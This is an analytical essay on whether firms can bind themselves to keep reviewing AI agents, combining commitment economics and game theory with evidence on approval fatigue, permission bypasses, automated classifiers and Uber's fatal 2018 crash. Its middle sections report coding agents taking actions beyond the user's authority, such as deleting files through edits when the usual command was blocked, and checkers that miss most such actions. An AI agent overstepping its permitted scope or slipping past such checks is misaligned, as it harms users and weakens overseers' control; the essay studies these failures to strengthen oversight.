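# Can Firms Bind Themselves to Keep Reviewing Their AI Agents?

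## What a review threshold is and what makes a promise to keep it binding

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that plans and carries out a series of actions towards a goal someone has set. Unlike a chatbot that only tells a customer how refunds work, an agent can look up the order, judge whether the customer qualifies and send the money. Firms that use agents commonly have a person, or a second automated system, check some of those actions. Checking takes time and money, so a firm that adopts a strict rule may later find reasons to loosen it. Since the 1950s economists have studied how people and organisations can bind themselves in advance against such changes of mind. Their analysis also applies to a firm that wants its future managers to keep checking its agents.

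There is no agreed definition of an agent, but most agents plan, decide and act over several steps with some independence, according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists refund approval among the tasks that suit an agent, because such decisions involve exceptions and context that fixed rules handle badly.

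A review threshold is the line above which someone must check an agent's action before it takes effect. Suppose an online retailer's agent handles 1,000 refunds a day, 100 of them above $200. A person checks those 100 before the money leaves, and the agent pays the rest by itself. The firm's review threshold is $200. Other thresholds may be based on the type of action, such as deleting a database, or on a risk score.

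### Forms of review

Firms set review thresholds because people cannot approve everything an agent does. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of an international meeting of scientists and developers, treats approving each action as impossible once agents carry out long chains of them. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how engineers build agents, describes three common arrangements. The agent may pause for approval before every consequential action, act first and present the result for inspection, or run alone until some signal, such as an irreversible step or low confidence, makes it stop and call a person. The refund firm's rule is an example of the third arrangement, with the refund amount as the signal.

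The firm could also have a person inspect 20 of the 900 smaller refunds each day after they are issued, which would reveal a pattern of errors but not prevent them. It could run a second model that compares every refund with the order history and holds back any that look unusual. IMDA recommends automated monitoring alongside human approval, and that the system refuse an action by default when no reviewer can be reached. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that software developers also oversee their agents before work starts, by restricting their settings and drafting plans with them, in addition to watching them run and reviewing what they produce.

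One form of review cannot simply replace another. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong detail in a later step. A manager at the refund firm might approve the agent's procedure and never see that the agent later entered $1,900 instead of $190.

The firm is therefore choosing an oversight level, meaning how much of the agent's activity is checked, who checks it, and what power they have to stop it. The firm can lower that level without changing the $200 figure, for instance by giving each reviewer twice as many cases. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that if approvals are a formality, the agent's real autonomy is higher than the written policy implies. A better measure of oversight is the catch rate, the share of harmful actions that review stops. A firm can estimate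 it with planted tests, which are harmless actions that look dangerous and are added to the reviewers' queue. Reviewers' attention tends to fade as they keep reviewing, so the catch rate can fall even if the threshold stays the same.

Lowering the oversight level is also technically easy. *Externalization in LLM Agents* describes autonomy as a setting that operators can adjust for each task and each tool. IMDA presents a case study of CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent. A user's permission for CodeBuddy to edit files lapses at the end of the session, but permission to run a shell command can become permanent for that command or project. At the refund firm, someone with the right password could raise the review threshold from 200 to 2,000 in under a minute.

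### Why a firm might drop the threshold

Suppose the manager does that in June. The reason could be present bias, rivalry or learning, and the difference between them matters a lot.

Present bias is the tendency to give extra weight to immediate costs and benefits. Suppose a review costs $10 in staff time on the day and saves, on average, $12 in wrongly paid refunds that would otherwise surface weeks later. A present-biased manager multiplies everything later than today by a factor β below 1. In January, both amounts are in the future, so with β = 0.7 the manager values a planned review at 0.7 × $12 − 0.7 × $10 = $1.40 and plans to do it. When the refund arrives, the $10 cost is immediate and counts in full, while the later $12 saving counts as only 0.7 × $12 = $8.40. The review now looks like a loss of $1.60, so the manager approves the refund without it. With these numbers, the manager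 plans and then skips only reviews that cost between $8.40 and $12. Reviews that cost less still happen, and those that cost more were never worth planning.

*Commitment Contracts* (Bryan, Karlan and Nelson, 2009), a review of the economics of self-binding, gives the general form. A person values a stream of outcomes at u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + …), where u₀ is today's benefit, u₁ and u₂ are benefits in later periods, and δ is the ordinary discount factor per period of delay (1 in the refund example).

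The resulting change of mind is called time inconsistency, which means preferring one course when planning and another when the moment arrives, with no new information. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, worked out when it occurs. In his model, a decision-maker weights each future date by its distance from the present. The decision-maker keeps to a plan only if that weight falls at a constant rate, so that a date t periods away has weight k^t, with k fixed. The relative importance of 1957 and 1958 is then the same in 1957 as it was in 1956, so the decision-maker confirms the old plan. Any other pattern leads the decision-maker to abandon plans even when every forecast behind them came true.

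It is uncertain how well this describes firms. The evidence comes mostly from individuals, and the pattern is far from universal among them. In a Philippine study that Bryan and colleagues review, researchers asked clients of a microfinance lender to choose between 200 pesos now and 250 in a month, and then between 200 pesos in six months and 250 in seven. Some 28% were more patient in the second choice. An Indian study with real money found the same pattern in 20% of participants. Strotz allowed that his decision-maker could be a firm, and a firm might behave this way even if no one in it is impatient by temperament. A manager whose budget pays for reviewers this quarter, while the losses fall on a successor, has much the same incentives as a person with a low β.

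Competition would put pressure on even a perfectly patient manager, with β = 1, to abandon the threshold. If a competitor stops reviewing, it saves the wages and can pay refunds in seconds, and the firm's customers may begin to leave. Keeping the threshold then does cost the firm more. But the competitor's decision isn't evidence that review fails to catch bad refunds unless the competitor's losses are also known. Whether keeping the threshold is profitable depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

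New evidence is a good reason to change the rule. Planted tests might show that reviewers approve everything, even bad refunds, so the $10 buys nothing. Or a new automated check might stop more bad refunds at $1 apiece. Current guidance provides for such changes. OpenAI advises human oversight of large refunds "until confidence in the agent's reliability grows", and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes approval requirements that relax as agents demonstrate their reliability.

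A good commitment therefore resists present bias and rivalry but gives way to learning. This is difficult because all three lead the firm to make the same change, raising the threshold in a settings file. Bryan and colleagues give the example of a runner, Rachel, who signs a contract before a ten-mile training session to pay a friend $1,000 if she walks. Halfway round she wants to walk. She may be giving in to the weakness the contract was meant to defeat, or she may have discovered something about how hard the run would be that she did not know, or had forgotten, at the start. An observer can't tell which from her choices alone, and in the second case the contract makes her worse off. At the refund firm, a manager who is short of money also has every reason to describe the change as learning. Catch rates and losses measured by someone other than the manager would help to tell the cases apart.

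### Commitment devices and credible promises

Strotz identified two options for someone who expects to abandon a plan. One is to choose only among plans that the later self will follow. A refund firm that did this would count on a review only if the expected saving were at least 10 ÷ 0.7, or about $14.30, because it will still want to do those reviews when they come due. If bigger refunds carry bigger expected losses, it would set its review threshold somewhere above $200 and accept the extra errors. The other option is precommitment, which Strotz described as fixing one's future conduct, either irrevocably or by arranging a penalty for misbehaviour. *"Eyes Open" Self Control* cites an earlier example from the economist Alfred Marshall, who observed that the poor bought coal and alcohol in small, expensive quantities to avoid keeping a stock at home. Strotz was the first theorist to attribute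 the need for precommitment to inconsistent discounting.

Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) treats commitment as a way to influence somebody else. In one example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay only $16,000. If he simply announces that $16,000 is his limit, the seller has little reason to believe him, because he would still gain by paying $18,000. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Since any higher price would now gain him less than $4,000 and lose him $5,000, the limit is real, and a seller who can see the bet has to believe it.

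The bet makes the buyer's promise credible, meaning that it will be in his interest to keep it when the time comes. The bet is a commitment device, an arrangement made now that removes a later option or makes it less attractive. Bryan and colleagues use the term only for arrangements aimed at one's own weakness and exclude those with a strategic purpose towards others. The refund firm's case requires the wider sense, because the firm faces a rival as well as its own impatience.

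Commitment devices range from hard to soft. Breaking a hard commitment brings a material penalty, while breaking a soft one brings only embarrassment or a sense of failure. The hardest commitments make breach impossible. Bryan and colleagues' example of a hard commitment is a savings account in which the saver forfeits interest for missing a deposit, and their soft example is an ordinary account labelled "Hawaiian Vacation". They think soft commitments are probably more common, but concede that economic theory explains them poorly.

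A technical limit on an agent is not a commitment by the firm to keep that limit, though it is easily mistaken for one. IMDA's guidance describes Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company that runs its payroll with an agent. The agent's transfers must stay under a ceiling, and secure hardware blocks anything outside the agent's authority. The agent cannot raise the ceiling, but the human resources director declares a new one before each monthly run, so the company remains free to raise it.

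### Five tests of a promise

The refund firm might promise on its website that a person checks every refund above $200. We can judge how much such a promise is worth by asking five questions, which apply equally to contracts, board rules and laws.

Schelling noted that a person can stake a reputation on a promise only if others learn both what was promised and what happened. Customers cannot see the refund firm's settings or tell whether a reviewer read a case before approving it. When conduct is hidden, Schelling suggested, the parties may have to base the bargain on something they can observe, such as specified samples of performance. The firm could, for example, have an outside auditor inspect fifty approvals a month.

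A promise to keep reviewing binds only if breaking it costs more than it gains. To the present-biased manager, skipping a day's 100 reviews is worth $160, so a penalty imposed the same day must exceed $160. A penalty that arrives weeks later must exceed 160 ÷ 0.7, or about $229, because the manager discounts it too. If only one breach in ten is detected, the delayed penalty must be nearly $2,300 for each day of breach, and that doesn't account for customers lost to a rival. A penalty that is too small can be worse than none. In the runner example, if Rachel dislikes running enough, she will walk anyway and also lose the $1,000.

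A promise to keep a review threshold binds a firm only if someone can enforce it and wants it kept. Schelling observed that corporations have a "right" to be sued. This right lets them make binding promises, such as a promise to repay a loan, and nobody would lend to a company without it. Customers waiting for a refund would mostly prefer that no one checked it. An insurer that covers fraudulent payouts wants the checks done, and a contract could entitle it to refuse claims if the firm stops doing them.

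A promise is more binding if weakening it is slow or difficult. A firm can edit a promise on its website in an afternoon. Contracts are firmer, but whoever can enforce one can also agree to relax it, which is called renegotiation. Schelling saw this flaw in his own example, where the seller could offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet. Bets with many people would be harder to undo. Delay also helps against present bias. If any change to the threshold takes effect only after 90 days, the cost and the saving both lie in the future again, the manager's sum returns to +1.4, and the manager prefers to keep the reviews even with no penalty. Delay helps much less against a rival, because the rival will still be there in 90 days.

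The last requirement is that the promise can still change when the evidence improves. Strotz thought people do not precommit more often because they are uncertain about the future and will also give something up to keep their options open. This requirement conflicts with the one that weakening be slow. If the reviews turn out to catch nothing, a 90-day wait costs the refund firm 100 × $10 × 90 = $90,000 for no benefit. The firm could write an exception in January that lets the threshold move sooner once planted tests show that an automated check catches at least as many bad refunds as the reviewers do. But if the exception leaves any room for judgement, the manager could use it to pass off a budget cut as a response to new evidence, so someone else should run the tests.

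## How human review of AI agents weakens in use

Review of an agent can shrink without anyone deciding to end it. A manager may raise the review threshold, reviewers may stop reading what they approve, users may turn off approval prompts, a vendor may change a product's default setting, or agents may produce more work than people can check. The best records of this come from programming. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that software engineering accounted for nearly half of the agent actions sampled from its public interface.

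### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. In manual mode, it asks permission before each edit or command, however minor. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported in August that users approve 97% of these prompts. When the agent instead presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39% of the time.

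The 97% doesn't prove that people have stopped reading, because most commands an agent proposes are harmless and an alert reviewer would approve them too. People may also reject a plan over taste or method, so a rejection doesn't necessarily mean they caught a danger. To measure attention, Anthropic needed cases that a reviewer should clearly reject.

The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran either way. In this planted test, 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command and 910 approved it.

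Testers also caught fewer dangerous commands as prompts accumulated, stopping about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. That drop shows approval fatigue, the decline in a reviewer's attention as approval requests pile up. Fatigue within the session can't explain why the rate was so low at the start. Testers may have learned from other software to click through approval prompts.

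Anthropic tested the same commands in auto mode, where a classifier (a model that allows or blocks each proposed action) replaces the person. The classifier blocked 937 commands, or 89%, and its rate did not change with the length of the session. It blocked 800 commands that the testers approved and allowed only 6 that they blocked. Requiring approval from both the classifier and a person would therefore have stopped 943 commands, only 6 more than the classifier alone.

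The setting was artificial, since the testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command wiped a disk. A programmer guarding a live customer database might read more carefully. But people who know they are being evaluated also have some reason to be more careful than usual. A larger concern is that Anthropic was testing its own product, which it had commercial reasons to promote. Anthropic reports in the same announcement that business customers who adopt auto mode submit about 25% more code changes.

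Others in the industry accept the basic finding about human attention. Gomes and McPeak, writing for the coding-tool company Cursor, also observe that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts, although they too were introducing an automated reviewer. Willison, an independent programmer, responded to the announcement in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). He agrees that constant confirmation prompts do not produce safe behaviour, but points out that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands. He also wanted more independent verification of Anthropic's separate results on malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads.

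### Standing permissions, bypasses and defaults

Users who tire of the prompts can also get rid of them. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets the agent run certain shell commands without asking. The share was growing by roughly one percentage point a week. Many of these rules allow anything that runs through a general-purpose interpreter such as Python, which in practice means almost any command. A programmer who only wanted to stop approving routine test scripts may have let far more commands skip review than intended.

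A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses all permission checks. In that mode, a person has almost no chance of stopping a harmful command before it runs. Sixty-two percent of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

The vendor can also move the threshold. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise customers at first had to choose it, but the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists auto mode as the built-in default on every plan from version 2.1.283. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. Customers who had fixed their own setting kept it, but a firm that had relied on the old default lost step-by-step human approval without any of its managers deciding on the change.

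For some users, however, the new default meant more checking. Auto mode suspends the broadest standing permissions while it is on, so commands that used to run unexamined now go to the classifier. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user. Gusto, one of the firms Anthropic describes, adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing its engineers to bypass the checks entirely. The same change can replace a careful reviewer at one firm and add checks at another that had none.

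### How good the automated check is

The case for the new default depends on how well the classifier performs outside the tester study. Anthropic looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It found harmful actions that the user had not explicitly asked for, and that were serious enough to damage a live system, in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The comparison is suggestive, but users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and a model, not a person, graded the harm.

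Anthropic's earlier engineering account, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, was more cautious. The classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. In most of the misses the engineers examined, it had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. For instance, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The company wrote that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every prompt carefully.

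Independent researchers got much worse results when they made the limits of a task unclear. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. Each request made the user's aim clear but not exactly what the agent could touch. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went beyond the user's authority. This was partly because the classifier did not examine edits to files inside the project, which made up more than a third of all the actions that changed something. Agents could delete things through such edits when the usual command was unavailable. Among the 160 actions the classifier did examine, it missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the legitimate ones. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% to a different workload and do not treat the two figures as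 contradictory.

Newer products still do poorly on these tasks. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reran them in November on Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. Claude Code's automated checker approved 54% of the actions outside the permitted scope, Codex's approved 93% and Qwen Code's approved 80%. The Claude Code figure is based on only 24 such actions. None of the three checkers was significantly more likely to block a forbidden action than a permitted one.

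Yang and colleagues also found out why the checkers missed so many forbidden actions. Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. One request, for example, asked the agent to delete old experiment files without mentioning that it could delete only the user's own. When the researchers added the missing rules to the requests, the checkers' miss rates on those actions fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and the checkers also blocked fewer legitimate actions. When the agents redid the complete tasks with the rules stated, they proposed no forbidden actions.

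These experiments tested automated checkers, so they can't establish that people would have done better on the same cases. An experienced colleague might know whose files they were, but might also click "approve" without looking. The experiments do show an easily overlooked drawback of replacing people. A reviewer at the refund firm may know that a certain supplier's customers often claim twice, or that nobody refunds gift cards in cash. If the firm never wrote those rules down, a classifier that takes over the reviewer's queue will not have them.

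### Oversight by interruption

People may also approve fewer actions individually because they have found another way to supervise. Anthropic's autonomy study, published in February 2026 while manual approval was still the default, compared Claude Code users by experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and those with about 750 used it in more than 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent before it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when needed.

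Some of the extra trust may be well founded. Among Anthropic's staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. A firm that relaxed its rules on evidence like that would be learning, which a good commitment should allow.

Interruptions are weak evidence of safety, however. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and another 17% of interruptions came from users who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive. Neither figure measures how many harmful actions users stopped. The users who reached 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start. An interruption usually comes after the agent has started, which matters far more for a refund that has already left the bank than for draft code. Anthropic warns that software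 is unusually easy to supervise this way because people can test the output before releasing it.

Humans were also less involved in harder work. On Anthropic's public interface, some form of human involvement accompanied 87% of agent actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. This may be partly because long tasks have so many steps and partly because experienced users take on more of the complex work. Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require approval of every action and should ask whether people are in a position to monitor and intervene. The objection to mandatory approval is reasonable, but a firm would then have to show that somebody is actually watching, which is harder.

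### When output outgrows the reviewers

A firm can also reduce review by asking for more output. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed code change, which a colleague traditionally reads before it is merged into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its target in the tenth of the twelve months.

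By then there were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so the load per reviewer had doubled. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to about 84%. Human reviewers also commented on a smaller share of changes, down from about 39% to 21%, while the share they approved without comment held steady at about half. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved twice as many as before without comment.

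A rough calculation, assuming the starting shares held in early 2025, is that 11 of every 100 changes made then went without human review and 39 received a written comment. By April 2026, there were 310 changes for every earlier 100. About 99 of them went without human review, nine times as many as before, and about 65 received a comment. People were commenting on more changes in total than before the mandate. Human review shrank only relative to the work that needed it, which a manager could easily miss.

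The share of changes that reversed earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but caution that such measures miss slow-growing defects, serious incidents and code that becomes harder to maintain. The company was also unusually enthusiastic about AI and did not limit spending on the tools. Its official target counted merged changes, so it measured the gain in speed but not the change in who reviewed the code. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for the coverage and depth of review alongside those for output, and deciding in advance which changes can go through without human review.

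Evidence from other organisations is less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of the changes with no trace of AI. They reviewed changes with such traces less often, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. It may therefore reflect the habits of particular programmers more than any special treatment of AI-written code. Among people running fleets of agents, the review rate fell below 30%, but it had been only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use.

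Firms may turn to automated review because they already have too much to review, as interviews in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) suggest. The paper's survey results do not support the idea that AI review solves this problem. Between 13% and 23% of respondents let AI write review comments autonomously, while 79% used AI to understand a change before judging it, which may improve a person's review instead of replacing it.

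### Uber's second operator

Uber's self-driving test cars are an older and much better documented case. In 2017, each car on public roads in Tempe, Arizona, carried two employees. One sat behind the wheel, ready to take over, while the other followed the car's path on a laptop and noted unusual events. Investigators from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that Uber merged the two jobs into one during September and October of that year. Uber said the change let it run more test cars, and that a new tablet had made note-taking simple enough for the person at the wheel to do.

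On the night of March 18, 2018, one of these cars struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The driving software had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier but never classified her as a pedestrian. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact and then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had designed in this delay because it feared false alarms, and it counted on the operator to step in. The operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. On this trip, she had looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving, and records showed that her account was streaming a television show throughout. She looked up about one second before the crash.

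Uber had a camera pointed at the operator. Managers rarely checked the recordings, usually only after someone had reported a possible violation, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had looked at hers. The company had reason to worry, because in the preceding year it had identified 18 operators who broke its phone rule. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause. The contributing factors included Uber's ineffective oversight of operators and its lack of adequate measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that usually works.

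A second employee might not have prevented the death, since that person's job had been to record events, not to watch the road. But someone in the next seat would probably have noticed a colleague watching television. Replacing the second operator with the tablet kept the recording but removed the incidental check that came with having another person in the car.

Uber restored that check when it resumed testing on public roads in December 2018. Each car again carried two people, and the second now had an explicit duty to monitor the road and the driving system. Uber also installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the person at the wheel looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor.

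A comparable tightening at a firm using AI agents is harder to confirm. Amazon's retail website had several serious outages in one week of March 2026, including one that lasted six hours, according to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*. After the outages, The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reported, citing an internal email obtained by the Financial Times, that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for all AI-assisted changes. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that it had no such requirement, that only one of the incidents was related to AI, and that none involved AI-written code. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Amazon adopted the rule, let alone whether its engineers follow it.

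### Erosion or replacement

Some of this decline is a real loss of oversight, and some comes from firms replacing human review with a better check. If the tester study is even roughly right about blatant dangers, a firm that replaces tired reviewers with a good classifier catches several times as many of them. A promise that forced the firm to keep relying on people would make it less safe. But the classifier may be a poor substitute where the limits of a task are unwritten, and Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. A firm would need to compare the two checks on the kinds of action its own agents take.

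The human review that a firm automates may also have served more than one purpose. Code review finds defects, but it also spreads knowledge among programmers, as He and colleagues note. An automated reviewer could find defects as well as people do and still leave the firm with fewer employees who understand its code. Uber made a similar mistake when it automated note-taking and lost the note-taker, who had also been a witness.

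Erosion can also produce accurate evidence in favour of ending review. Suppose the refund firm's reviewers catch 17% of bad refunds when fresh, so that each $10 review saves $12. The firm then lengthens their queue until they catch only 5%. The saving per review falls to about $3.50, and even a perfectly patient manager would now want to stop. But the reviews were worth their cost before the firm overloaded the reviewers, and a shorter queue might make them so again.

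The choice of comparison therefore matters as much as the measurement. Anthropic asked whether auto mode was at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts, a sensible question for a vendor choosing a default. A firm deciding whether to keep its reviewers should also test them with fewer cases and more time per case. Otherwise, a manager who wants to cut the reviewers could make them look ineffective by running the planted tests at the end of a long shift.

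## How rivals' choices decide whether binding yourself pays

A firm can lose money by promising to keep its human reviewers while its rival promises nothing, even if fair tests show that the reviewers are worth their wages. Whether it does depends on how the rival responds, as two small games can illustrate.

### Two games between refund firms

Suppose two online retailers each choose between strict review, with a $200 threshold, and lax review, with a $2,000 threshold. If both are strict, each earns 6 in profit (the unit doesn't matter). If both are lax, each earns 3, because fraud rises and neither takes customers from the other. If only one is strict, it pays for reviewers, loses customers who want their money sooner, and earns 1, while its lax rival earns 8. In the table, the firm's profit comes first and the rival's second.

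| | Rival strict | Rival lax |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm strict** | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| **Firm lax** | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

Against a strict rival, a firm earns 8 by being lax and 6 by being strict. Against a lax rival, it earns 3 by being lax and 1 by being strict. Lax review therefore dominates, meaning it pays more whatever the rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both firms choose lax review and earn 3 each, although each would earn 6 if both were strict.

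In this game, a firm makes itself worse off if it makes a unilateral commitment, one that holds whatever rivals do. Suppose it signs an irrevocable contract to keep the $200 threshold. Its rival would then earn 6 with strict review and 8 with lax review, so the rival chooses lax review and the firm's profit drops from 3 to 1. Anthropic has made a similar argument against limiting its own models while competitors keep advancing theirs.

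A conditional commitment does better. If the firm credibly commits to being strict only if its rival is, the rival can earn 6 by being strict or 3 by being lax, so it chooses strict and both firms earn 6. The threat to be lax needs no enforcement, because a firm with a lax rival wants to be lax anyway. But once the rival is strict, the firm could earn 8 by breaking its promise to be strict, so the rival needs some reason, such as a penalty, to believe that it won't.

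If both firms adopt "strict if you are", they could both end up strict or both end up lax, since either outcome follows their rules. *Observable Strategies, Commitments, and Contracts* (2014) analyses rules that depend on an opponent's rule, and finds that players can cooperate knowing only which broad class each other's rule belongs to. The refund firms could then reach an equilibrium, a set of choices where neither firm gains by changing only its own, worth close to 6 each, or one worth barely more than 3. Rivals who try to agree on the outcome by talking to each other may face antitrust problems.

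Suppose a lax firm with a strict rival earns 5 instead of 8, and the other payoffs stay the same. A firm's best reply to a strict rival is now to be strict, which earns 6, but its best reply to a lax rival is still to be lax. This is an assurance game, because each firm is willing to be strict if it is sure the other will be.

Without that assurance, both may stay lax. If a firm thinks its rival will be strict with probability p, strict review earns it 1 + 5p on average and lax review earns 3 + 2p, so strict review pays only if p is above two-thirds. If the firm binds itself first, the rival no longer doubts that it will be strict. The rival then earns 6 from strict review and 5 from lax review, so it chooses strict review too, and the firm's profit rises from 3, when both were lax, to 6. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same irrevocable contract reduced the firm's profit by 2.

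### What puts a market in one game or the other

The number to estimate is how much a firm would earn by relaxing its reviews while its rival stayed strict. Customers can reduce those earnings by leaving. Shoppers waiting for refunds are unlikely to leave, since most of them would rather have no review at all. A company that pays its staff through an outside firm's payroll agent has much more to lose from an error and might well pay extra for review.

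Accidents also lower the lax firm's payoff, but only by the share of the cost it bears. Suppose its errors would cost 3 in lost business. If customers know whose agent failed, the lax firm loses all 3 and its payoff drops from 8 to 5, which creates the assurance game. If customers blame both firms equally, each loses 1.5. The lax firm then keeps 6.5, still more than the 6 it would earn by also reviewing strictly, so the prisoner's dilemma remains. Public incident reports that name the firm responsible could therefore make strict review more profitable, even if the number of accidents stays the same.

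Winner-take-all prizes have the opposite effect. If the first retailer to offer instant refunds would keep most of the market for years, being the only lax firm might be worth 20. Such prizes are probably rare among firms that only use agents, because shoppers can quickly switch stores. They are more plausible among companies that develop AI models. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the pressure on these companies to race into impatience, harm to others and the contest for the prize. Clearer blame would address only the harm to others.

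### When reputation is enough

The prisoner's dilemma is less bleak if the same firms meet every quarter. Suppose each stays strict as long as the other always has, and goes lax for good after the first lapse, a strategy known as a grim trigger. Let δ be the value today of one unit of profit next quarter. Staying strict earns 6 every quarter, worth 6/(1 − δ) in total. Cheating earns 8 this quarter and 3 in every later one, worth 8 + 3δ/(1 − δ). The firm has no reason to cheat if

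6/(1 − δ) ≥ 8 + 3δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying through by 1 − δ gives 6 ≥ 8 − 5δ, so δ must be at least (8 − 6)/(8 − 3) = 0.4. The numerator is the immediate gain from cheating, and the denominator is the difference between the payoffs from cheating unpunished and from being lax together.

A company that borrows at 2% a quarter has a δ of about 0.98, well above the minimum. But if a firm earns 20 instead of 8 by being the only lax one, the minimum rises to (20 − 6)/(20 − 3), or about 0.82. Slow detection also raises it. If the rival takes four quarters to notice, the lax firm earns 8 four times before the punishment starts, and the condition becomes δ⁴ ≥ 0.4, which requires a δ of at least about 0.80. With both the higher payoff and the slower detection, the minimum is about 0.95.

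A manager who has a one-in-five chance of leaving each quarter, and doesn't care what happens afterwards, has a δ of only about 0.98 × 0.8 = 0.78. That is high enough for the original game but not for either of the harder versions. Present bias also raises the minimum δ. With the β of 0.7 from the refund example, the minimum in the original game rises from 0.4 to about 0.49.

Even a firm that meets the condition may never become strict, because two firms that expect each other to be lax have no reason to change. The punishment also harms everyone else, because both firms end strict review. A rival that mistook a software fault for a deliberate lapse could set off the collapse that the arrangement was meant to prevent.

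Customers can punish a firm too. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when the threat of losing customers keeps a seller honest if no court will enforce its promises. To make the threat as strong as possible, they assumed that a seller that delivers poor quality to one customer loses all of its customers in the next period and cannot return to the industry under a new name. Sellers still always cheat at the ordinary competitive price, because that price only just covers the cost of good quality and leaves an honest seller no future profit to lose.

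Good quality survives if customers pay a premium above cost and the future premiums are worth more than the one-time gain from cheating. For a firm whose sales volume stays the same, the smallest sufficient premium is the interest rate times the saving from cheating. Dropping its reviews would save the refund firm about $90,000 a quarter, so at 2% interest it would need to earn only $1,800 a quarter on top of the reviewers' wages. (Klein and Leffler let a cheating seller expand its output, which makes the premium somewhat larger.)

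That figure is so low because every customer finds out when the firm stops reviewing. If customers had only a one-in-fifty chance each quarter of finding out, the necessary premium would be fifty times as large, or $90,000 a quarter, and they would have to pay for the reviewers twice. This is a serious problem for a firm whose customers cannot see its reviews. But according to *Quality-Ensuring Profits*, a few discerning customers may be enough to keep a seller honest, and so may a legal penalty too small to make fraud unprofitable by itself. For example, a payroll firm might keep its reviewers to hold on to one large client with the right to inspect its records.

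Price competition can therefore weaken review even if no rival has cut its own reviews. It pushes profit margins towards zero, which removes the future income that made honesty worthwhile. Klein and Leffler's other remedy is for the seller to invest in things it could not resell, such as brand advertising. The seller would lose that investment if its customers left, so it has more reason to keep them.

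### Commitments that rivals cannot see clearly

Binding first pays in the assurance game because the rival knows the firm is strict. In practice, the rival may see only a press release or an auditor's summary. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, concluded that even slight uncertainty about what the first mover has done eliminates the advantage of moving first.

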